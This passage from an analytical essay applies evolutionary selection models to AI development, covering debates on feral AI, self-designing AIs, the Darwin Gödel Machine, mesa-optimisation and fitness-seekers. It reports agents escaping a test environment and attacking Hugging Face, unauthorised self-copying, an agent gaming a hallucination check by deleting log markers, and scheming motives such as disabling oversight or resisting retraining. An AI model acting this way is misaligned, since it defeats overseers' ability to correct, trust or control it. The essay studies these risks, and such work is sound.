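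Boudry is right about the explanation, but a forecast has to include later stages of selection, whatever we call them. If platforms prefer addictive chatbots, knowing that a human manager wanted them will not make them less common.

The most serious objection comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who argue that breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that did not help them escape, such as milk yield. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in intelligence that lets people control them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from explicit programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

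Chess programs show that greater skill need not bring a desire for power. But they are weak evidence about general-purpose agents, for a reason given in Boudry's own paper with Friederich. A chess program does not know what it is or how people trained it. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do know these things, because those systems will be more powerful. Such a system could work out what its developers were testing for, which no chess program or cow can do.

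Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI system would hide selfish aims from its developers only if it already had such aims, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair criticism of the explanation, but selection can spread a trait it did not create. Boudry himself says models produce deceptive text because they learned from people's writing. If some models deceive more than others and their developers fail to notice, deceptive models can become more common, whatever made them deceptive.

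### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter that PNAS published in July 2026 alongside *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, for example, 10,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

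Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is a risk but points out that until recently breeders also had to judge by appearances alone. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because a breeder's mistake usually affected one herd or crop, whereas a developer can release millions of copies of a model before its first serious failure.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that it could give AI systems leverage over people and help them to replicate. Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive, because a released model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving anyone. That claim seems too strong. If customers renew their subscriptions because a chatbot's false answers impress them, and its developer builds the next version from the most popular existing one, success at deceiving people affects what is copied, whether or not the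 chatbot has a motive.

As evidence that the threat may be close, Müller and colleagues cite two preprints reporting that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to persist, pass on their differences and leave further copies without anyone's permission.

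The same distinction applies to an incident that a reader raised in the comments on Boudry's essay. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The reader argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The agents had escaped their developers' control, but, like escaped animals, they would start a feral population only if they reproduced.

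Müller and colleagues argue that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can cause harm too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree more about how likely such agents are than about whether to allow them.

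Any such ban needs a way to tell when a system has come too close to reproducing on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or other components persist in later versions;
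- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- what selection pressures act on it, such as benchmarks, user engagement or the need to avoid removal;
- what access it has to outside computers, robots or institutions.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of each agent's prompts, adapters, merged models and other components. Before release, developers would have to meet conditions such as independent logging of risky actions and a successful shutdown test. Most of these conditions are things a system must or must not do, rather than numerical thresholds.

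A numerical threshold could limit the average number of further copies made from each unauthorised copy before someone removes it. If that average stays below 1, the lineage dies out. Regulators would want to set the limit well below 1, because variants that are better at surviving removal could raise the average.

### A rejected model that may have descendants

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, but in internal tests the model sometimes does things it has no permission to do. The company cancels the release and keeps the model's weights for further training.

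Boudry would expect the company to cancel the release, since he argues that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. Hendrycks allows for cautious developers but predicts that less careful rivals will overtake them. One company's decision wouldn't show whether that will happen.

The rejected model would have no copies in public use, but it could still contribute most of its weights to a later model that has millions of copies. If its fault arose late in training, the company could go back to the base model and train it differently. But later versions might acquire the fault again if something in the base model makes it easy to learn.

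Boudry describes retraining as a form of selection, but in the Price equation it is part of transmission. The difference affects what the company should check, because rejecting a model removes whatever is unique to it, including faults nobody has found, while retraining it may remove only the faults the developers know about and can measure.

Better test results for a successor would not settle the matter either. The successor might have learned to stay within its authority in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. To tell which, the company would need tests that it had not encountered in training and could not easily recognise, as well as evidence of how it behaves in use.

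### When different choosers push in the same direction

Several groups influence which AI systems spread, and each controls a different step:

| Who chooses | What they control | What they tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which models to release and build on | High test scores, low costs, early release, few scandals |
| Buyers | How many copies to run | Useful or impressive results, low prices, little need for supervision |
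| Regulators | Which products may stay on the market | Compliance with rules and evidence of safety |
| Attackers | Which models to misuse or modify | Ability to cause damage and weak safeguards |

A system has to get through several of these steps, so a strong preference at one can outweigh the opposite preference at another. For example, safety tests might favour cautious systems, which ask permission before doing anything risky, but buyers might run more copies of bold ones, which don't ask and so need less attention.

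| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Released after developers' tests | 80 | 40 |
| Copies in use, at 100 and 250 per released system | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies left after regulators withdraw 5% and 30% | 7,600 | 7,000 |

Bold systems outnumber cautious ones until regulators intervene, and then cautious systems become more common. If attackers also run 1,000 copies of bold systems where regulators can't reach them, bold systems outnumber cautious ones again, by 8,000 to 7,600. Neither the developers' tests nor the buyers' preferences would have been enough to predict this result.

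The groups' choices consistently favour a trait when most groups want it, even for different reasons, and the groups that oppose it have little influence over copying. If half of all buyers want formal chatbots and the other half want informal ones, both kinds can survive. But if every group prefers systems that can work for longer without help, and each such system leaves 10% more copies than other systems do in each round, the ratio of their numbers to the others' will grow 2.6-fold over ten rounds.

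Obedience to the operator is another trait that nearly everyone wants, since buyers and attackers both want a system to follow their instructions. This supports Boudry's expectation that selection will favour docile systems, but a docile system may also obey a criminal. Refusing harmful requests is a different trait, which developers and regulators may favour but attackers will try to remove.

None of these groups wants a system that puts its own spread first. While people still control copying, that trait could become common only if it came with something they do want and they didn't notice it. For example, an agent that resists interruption might finish more tasks, and a company that measured only finished tasks would choose it. If the company also tested whether its agents stopped when told to, it could reject that agent and keep one that was almost as productive.

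## When AI systems design their successors

When a company picks the agent that stops when told to, it is choosing between designs that people made. AI systems now do a growing share of the design work. If they took it over, people might still decide which systems to run (selection, in terms of the Price equation), but the AI systems would determine how each generation differed from the last (transmission). Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

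In one mathematical model of AI systems designing their successors, fitness could fall to zero, while in another, adaptation would be many times faster than under selection alone. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how well AI systems design their successors.

### A tree of possible programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris points out that an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and that the number of possible successors is practically infinite. The number of programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing, but there are so many that a line of self-designing programs would almost never return to an earlier program.

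His branching tree of programs is therefore infinite and runs only one way. Evolution on it works as follows:

1. The process starts with one program, the root.
2. Each program designs its successors with certain probabilities. It might design program X 70% of the time and program Y 30% of the time. These probabilities follow from the program's own code, so people cannot set them.
3. People decide how much computing power a program's successors get, relative to what the program itself had. This is the program's fitness. People might base it on how well the program does a useful task, or on their impression of it.
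4. The successors design successors of their own, and the process repeats.

A program with a fitness of 2 passes on twice the computing power it had. In this model, people decide how much computing power each program passes on but cannot influence what its successors are like.

### The lineage exponent

A program's success lasts only if its descendants also do well. Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of computing power. A has a fitness of 3 but is a poor designer, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5.

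| Generations | Computing power of A's descendants | Computing power of B's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 96 | 2,217 |

A's lineage leads for five generations and then falls behind for good. Harris measures this kind of long-run success with the "lineage exponent" of a program *n*:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the computing power of all the program's descendants after *s* generations, if the program started with one unit. Its *s*-th root is the average factor by which the lineage has grown per generation. The exponent is 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B, because a single tripling at the start matters less to the average as *s* grows. When two lineages both have exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually makes up almost the whole population, however far behind it started.

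The exponent can fall from parent to descendant but never rise, because a descendant's lineage is part of its parent's. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step adds or subtracts 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it.

The root's exponent is 2. A program reached by two steps up and one down has a fitness of 1.625, the second highest of the eight programs in its generation. But its descendants' fitness can never exceed 1.75, so its exponent is 1.75 and its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. The same happens to any program with even one downward step in its ancestry.

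Nobody can calculate the exponent of a real AI system, because it depends on descendants that do not exist yet. Some lineages have no exponent. For example, if a lineage alternates between ever longer periods of fitness 1 and fitness 2, its average growth never settles. Developers could estimate an exponent from a few generations of descendants, but if they did this for A and B after five generations, they would pick the wrong program.

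### Fitness can fall to zero

Fisher's theorem requires successors to be of the same type as their parents, so it does not guarantee that mean fitness will rise when AI systems design their successors. Harris gives the counterexample of a tree with only one branch, where each program designs exactly one successor with half its own fitness. Mean fitness then falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and on towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there are never two programs to choose between. Adding branches would not help if fitness declined along all of them.

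An AI system could design a successor with lower fitness than its own. Fitness in this model is the computing power that people allocate, so a more capable successor could have lower fitness if people trusted it less. A temporary decline in fitness could also be the only route to a much better design.

Harris proves that mean fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Harris calls the second condition "η-locking".

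Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. The proof compares the locked copies that have a fitness above 1.9 with everything else:

1. These locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 per generation, and all their successors stay in the group.
2. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
3. Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by at most 2, but at least 10% of their successors are locked copies and join the group. The successors that remain outside it therefore multiply by at most 1.8.
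4. Everything outside the group grows more slowly than the group's fittest members, so the group takes over.

The same argument works for any value below 2, such as 1.99, so mean fitness must approach 2. Under the weaker condition that each program has at least a 10% chance of designing a successor as fit as itself, long-run growth is guaranteed only to be at least 10% of the maximum. That minimum is a factor of 0.2 per generation, which would shrink the population by four fifths each generation.

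The theorem implies that locked copies, which never design anything new, come to make up almost the whole population. Self-design continues only in a shrinking minority, which may still find better programs that produce locked copies in turn.

A company could come close to this condition by keeping every model's weights and continuing to run the old models in proportion to their merits. But in Harris's model a program's fitness never changes, whereas a real product can lose users when rivals improve, so locking a copy would preserve its design but not its fitness. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction between lineages and communication between AI systems. Communication matters because agents that exchange ideas can spread a good design without leaving descendants.

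Without an upper limit on fitness, the population may never settle near its best programs. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors make up nearly all of the population. If 10% of those successors are locked copies, 1% are fitter still and 89% are useless, then about 89% of the population will be useless. This can happen in every generation, even as mean fitness rises without limit.

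### When deception adds to fitness

Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. If fitness has an upper limit and η-locking holds, the population's fitness approaches the highest reachable total. That total requires both parts to be at their highest, so the population evolves towards being as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

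Even a small reward for deception is enough for deceptive programs to become the majority. Suppose the most capable honest programs have a fitness of 1.5 and equally capable deceptive ones have 1.6. If the deceptive programs start as 1% of the population, they make up more than half of it after 72 generations.

This result depends on deception never reducing capability or leading people to cut a program off. If evaluators in the example caught 10% of deceptive programs in each generation and gave their successors nothing, the average fitness of deceptive programs would fall to 1.44 and honest programs would outcompete them. Catching more than 6.25% would be enough. But selection would favour deceptive programs that are harder to catch, so the catch rate might not stay above that level.

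Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. AI systems could still exploit weaknesses in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. He also warns that high fitness does not guarantee safety, because a single badly misaligned program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others are close to the ideal.

### Selection, learning and search

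Harris does not assume that successors are better or worse than their parents. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao assume that successors improve, and calculate how fast. They use Brennan and Lo's model, in which a lineage grows fastest by choosing each action as often as it succeeds.

At the start of their main example, the probability that action *a* succeeds rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that chooses *a* 60% of the time. Everyone else still chooses it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how badly a population is adapted by its "growth regret", which is the growth rate it loses by not behaving in the best way. They compare three ways to reduce it:

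- **Darwinian:** Both lineages keep their behaviour, and the population adapts only because the better-adapted lineage grows faster.
- **Lamarckian:** Members of the badly adapted lineage also learn, and their offspring inherit what they have learned.
- **Agent-directed:** Before learning, they also create one or more variants of themselves and keep the best. They can choose how many to create.

Each round of learning closes a fixed share, λ, of the gap between the lineage's current behaviour, $f_t$, and the new best behaviour, $p_{new}$:

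$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\lambda\,(p_{new}-f_t)$$

Lo and Zhao set λ at 10%, so the probability of choosing *a* rises from 40% to 42%, then to 43.8%, and so on towards 60%. In the agent-directed version, each variant first closes a random share of the gap to 60%, between zero and half. An average variant would therefore reach 45%, and learning would then take it to 46.5%. The table gives the average number of generations the population needed in 200,000 simulations.

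| Growth regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the better-adapted lineage starts out rare. It gains about 8% on the rest of the population each generation (0.081 in natural logarithms), so it needs roughly 114 generations to make up half the population. If no lineage had the new behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because this model has no mutation. Lineages that learn do not have to wait for a rare type to spread.

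Each extra variant helps less than the last, because no variant can close more than half the gap. Creating more variants is therefore not always worthwhile. If each variant takes 5% of the resources needed for a round of learning, creating five uses the fewest resources overall. If variants can close at most a fifth of the gap, the problem is harder, but the best number falls to three.

Learning also weakens selection, because the better-adapted lineage loses its advantage as the badly adapted one approaches 60% and starts to behave almost identically. After ten rounds of learning, the badly adapted lineage chooses *a* about 53% of the time, and the better-adapted lineage's lead in growth has fallen from 0.081 to 0.010. Over all generations, the expected lead multiplies the better-adapted lineage's share by only about 1.5, which would take it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. Selection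 therefore contributes very little to the result that almost everyone ends up with the best behaviour.

However, with this change in the environment, learning makes the Lamarckian population adapt faster than the Darwinian one in the long run only if λ is more than about 7.8%. To find out whether learning or selection matters more, AI developers would have to compare how much each round of retraining improves a model with how quickly better models displace worse ones.

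### Adapting to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then ask what happens if the evaluator is mistaken. Suppose the best behaviour is still to choose *a* 60% of the time, but the evaluator treats 55% as ideal. Search and learning now take the lineage to 55%, where it stays. By the evaluator's measure, its performance improves as quickly as if the target were correct, and creating more variants only gets it to 55% sooner. Its actual growth regret never falls below:

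$$0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.55}+0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.45}\approx 0.0051$$

Selection can still correct the population as a whole, because the rare lineage that chooses *a* 60% of the time grows slightly faster. Once that lineage is common, the population's growth regret shrinks at a rate of about 0.010 per generation, which is twice 0.0051. The factor of two arises because halving the population's distance from the best behaviour cuts its regret to about a quarter.

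The self-improving lineage approaches the evaluator's target at a rate of 0.824 per generation, about 80 times as fast as selection. It halves its measured regret in less than one generation, while selection takes 68 generations to halve the population's true regret. Before that, the correct lineage would need about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population.

An evaluator with a slightly wrong target can still be useful. Moving from 40% to 55% removes about 94% of the badly adapted lineage's growth regret, whereas moving to 80% would leave the lineage worse off than if it had not changed. But selection would also respond faster to the larger error. The correct lineage would make up half the population after about 90 generations with a target of 80%, compared with 1,800 with a target of 55%, because the smaller error reduces growth much less.

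The correction also requires that the correct lineage still exists and that growth depends on actual results, which may not be true at AI companies. If a company used the same mistaken evaluator to decide which models to run, selection would favour the lineage at 55%, and the one at 60% would disappear. To catch the error, the company would need evidence from another source, such as what happened when customers used the models.

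Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the target and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. Real AI systems sometimes make changes that break them, so these assumptions probably make self-improvement look faster and steadier than it is. They also assume that the system never gets better at learning or at creating variants, which probably makes self-improvement look slower than it is. Many people expect recursive self-improvement to involve such gains, and because the model leaves them out, it cannot be used to determine whether improvement would accelerate.

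### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A working system provides some evidence about how often self-made changes help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had imagined a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and some code that let it run commands and edit files. It then repeated four steps 80 times:

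1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose an improvement and write it into its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

The agents improved their own tools and working methods. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could edit individual passages. Others made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best. The agents could not change the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents.

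The researchers ran the system separately on the benchmarks SWE-bench, where agents must fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, where they must complete tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
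| SWE-bench, with a newer language model in the same agents | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last three rows as evidence that the agents became better programmers in general instead of learning tricks for one benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there, which supports this. The evidence from the agent developed on Polyglot is much weaker, because it gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench.

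The archive made a large difference. A version without one always modified its latest working agent, much like Harris's tree with a single branch. One bad change then made every later improvement harder, and this version did worse on both benchmarks. The archive works rather like η-locking, because it keeps every working agent unchanged and gives each one some chance of being a parent again. But it doesn't give agents computing power in proportion to their scores, so Harris's theorem does not strictly apply.

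The best SWE-bench agent also had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, yet whose descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A rule that built only on the highest scorer could have missed those descendants. This is a small-scale example of the difference between fitness and the lineage exponent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade (an agent and its descendants).

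Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a better coding score would also be better at improving itself, because modifying an agent is a coding task. They tested part of this assumption by running a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at designing agents. But the two drops in score show that an agent's score is an imperfect predictor of what its descendants will achieve.

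The experiment also produced an example of a wrong target. The researchers had investigated whether the system could reduce hallucination, including agents' false claims to have used a tool. The check for these claims relied on markers in the agents' logs. According to Lo and Zhao, one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the problem.

The lineage in their theorem approaches the evaluator's target in small steps, and a target of 55% leaves it close to the best behaviour. The coding agent instead reached a perfect score by interfering with the check, so its score contained no information about how often it still hallucinated. The case also shows the limits of Harris's advice to use objective tests, because the score would have misled anyone who relied on it even though the agent did not have to win over a human judge.

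Later systems give AI more control over the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, so a fault in that procedure could affect every later agent.

### How much of AI research AI already does

People still take part in nearly all AI development, as far as outsiders can tell. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The figures come from Anthropic's own ratings of internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.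 Evidence from elsewhere is scarce, and *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available information as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

An AI system can do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If writing and reviewing code each took half of a project's time, a system that wrote code instantly would only double the project's pace.

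A modeller who applied Harris's tree to today's AI would therefore leave out the people who set the tasks and check the results. These people influence transmission as well as selection, because they can read a change and reject it whatever its score. For example, a reviewer could have noticed the missing markers by reading the code of the agent that removed them. But such checks are hard to keep up as the number of agents grows. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, and that about 50 of those reached a person.

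## What a system is selected for and what it pursues

A person who reads one of those transcripts can see what an agent did but often can't tell what it was trying to do. The selection criterion isn't a reliable guide, because agents kept for their high scores don't necessarily want high scores. What selection favours and what a system pursues are different senses of "optimised", and human evolution is the best-known case in which they differed.

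### From contraception to red doors

Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies, yet hardly anyone tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. People want food, sex and status. For most of human history, acting on these desires tended to produce surviving children, but contraception lets people have sex without having children.

The standard version of the argument for AI comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the measure that training uses to select a model the "base objective". If the model itself searches for actions that achieve some goal, they call that goal its "mesa-objective". Many systems have no such goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. For a model that does pursue a goal, and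 pursues it perfectly, the two objectives are related as follows:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{mesa}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce. Training looks for the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, while the model behaves in whatever way best serves its own objective. That objective affects the model's score only through its behaviour, so training can't distinguish between two models that behave identically for different reasons.

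Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will earn the same reward. If the next maze has a blue door and a red chair, the second agent will go to the chair. More practice with red doors would not have revealed the difference.

Sometimes the training environment contains the information needed to tell two goals apart, but training can't use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with no other way to turn it on. The reward arrives with the light, so an observer could work out that the reward depends on the light. But an agent that likes pressing the button and one that likes the light will both press it as often as they can, and training selects only on behaviour.

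They also give a reason to expect a system to pursue proxies for the base objective rather than the objective itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain learns to avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. Early humans also had no way to learn about DNA, so evolution would have had to build that knowledge into their brains. This obstacle is smaller for a language model, which can have access to text about how developers train and test models like it.

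Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny. Several writers have since scrutinised it.

### Was fitness ever the target?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. One gene has a light and a dark version, and 60% of the copies are light at the start. The breeder picks all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each light copy leaves an average of 45 descendants and each dark copy leaves 32.5, so the light version's share rises to 67.5%.

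The breeder wanted light moths and never thought about fitness. The figures 45 and 32.5 only measure how strongly the breeding favoured each version. Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection, which favours particular traits at particular times. When factories blackened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became more common. When the pollution cleared, light moths became common again.

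On this view, selection favoured a mixture of desires in people, including desires to have children and to look after them, and people still have these desires. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people had or wanted children. People also limited their families before modern contraception. Some foragers did so by infanticide, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, one pair of researchers recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that an AI system might keep to its training better than people appear to, because developers can train it on one constant criterion.

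A commenter on the post replied that breeding and natural selection differ causally. The breeder's taste for light moths determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, a moth's chances of survival determine which colour spreads, and the favoured colour changes whenever those chances do. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what natural selection favours than any colour is. The commenter also pointed out that the analogy requires only that people's old desires now have different consequences, not that people have lost them.

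Sotala then separated two versions of the argument. He accepts the weaker one, which is that a goal may stop serving the purpose it once served when circumstances change. He doesn't think human history supports the stronger one, which is that an AI system's behaviour will depart so far from what its developers trained it for as to become unrecognisable. The commenter thinks the argument needs only the weaker version. That version is enough to show that a modeller can't infer a system's goal from its selection criterion, but not to estimate how far the system's behaviour will depart from what developers wanted. The difficulty remains even when the criterion stays constant, as it did in the maze, where the reward was always for reaching the door.

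*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts human intelligence as an evolutionary success because it greatly increased the human population instead of driving people to extinction. That is true so far, but it concerns realised fitness, and a developer needs to know a system's goal to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### Different people or different training runs

Quintin Pope objects to a different part of the analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that evolution shaped how people learn, and that each person then acquires their values by learning. He estimates that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes. When that person dies, the next one starts learning from scratch.

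A modern adult who uses contraception grew up in the modern world, and so differs from the maze agent, which learned in one maze and then acted in another. A closer parallel to the agent would be someone who grew up as a forager and moved to a city at thirty. Pope compares ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs of the same learning process on different data. In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he argues that human learning and the brain's reward system are more informative than evolution about how training produces values.

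Pope illustrates the point with a car company whose owners, "insane space clowns", use landmines as hubcaps, so its vehicles sometimes explode. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from these explosions, since none of them would fit landmines. In an exchange collected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds to the example that the company had also built the world's most functional cars and come to dominate the market. Its rivals would then have some reason to study its methods and the accidents that came with them.

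*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that part of Pope's post misleads readers about evolutionary history, in particular the claim that animals lose everything they have learned when a generation dies. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. This objection matters more to Pope's explanation of why human abilities grew so fast than to his point about values.

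Pope is right that contraception is poor evidence of how a trained model will behave in a new setting. The analogy with evolution fits better when a company tries out many training methods and keeps those that yield the highest-scoring models. The company is selecting a learning process, as evolution did, and what each model learns to pursue also depends on its data. The red door example doesn't rely on either version of the analogy, since it involves one agent, one training run and a change of maze.

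### What reward does to a model

Developers who use reinforcement learning often describe a model as trying to maximise its reward. Alex Turner, who had himself believed this while writing a doctorate on the subject, rejected it in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument concerns methods such as REINFORCE, one of the simplest, which changes a model's weights after an action by:

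$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. The formula multiplies this change by the learning rate α and the reward *R* that followed the action, so a reward of 2 changes the weights twice as much as a reward of 1 would. The formula doesn't require the model to think about *R* or even to know that it exists.

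Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to update its weights each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens whatever processing led it to put the rubbish away. Later the robot may learn that it could change its own weights by pressing the button. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would then have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

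Turner responds to the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, as redness did in the maze. He thinks evolution shows that "selected for X" does not imply "tries to achieve X".

This refutes one argument for expecting reward-seeking AI, but it doesn't establish that such AI won't arise. Turner allows that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that training on many tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward because they would be useful in all of them. He also acknowledges that he didn't analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and tests. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will accept, and this earns a higher score, training can strengthen the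 reasoning.

### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a model that applies selection to the motivations inside an AI system. Mallen restates it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The members of the population are "cognitive patterns", meaning recurring parts of a model's processing that lead it to act in certain ways. The reasoning goes as follows:

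1. During training, different patterns lead the model to take different actions.
2. The actions have consequences, such as passing a test, earning a reward or pleasing a user.
3. Training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, and developers release a model that results.
4. A pattern's fitness is how much influence it has on the model's behaviour after release.
5. To predict the model's motivations, we look for patterns whose actions in training do most to give them that influence.

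Suppose one pattern makes a coding model solve problems properly and pass 60% of its tests, while another makes it use any available means to pass and it passes 90%. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its success rate, and the two start out equal, the second will have 98% of the influence after ten rounds. But if two patterns both lead the model to pass 90% of its tests, their shares never change, whatever goals they serve.

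Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several kinds of motivation that lead to roughly the same, maximally successful behaviour in training. It calls systems with either of the first two kinds in the table "fitness-seekers".

| Motivation | Why the system does well in training | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | Good results earn reward | Tamper with the score if it can |
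| Influence on how the model behaves after release | Good results get the model released | Give up reward to avoid being trained away |
| A long-term goal of almost any kind ("scheming") | Release brings power to pursue the goal later | Disable oversight or influence the training of later models |
| A mixture of local drives (a "kludge") | Each drive worked on the training tasks | Repeat old habits where they no longer fit |

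Even "high reward" can mean different things. Training methods often reinforce an action according to its "return", the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

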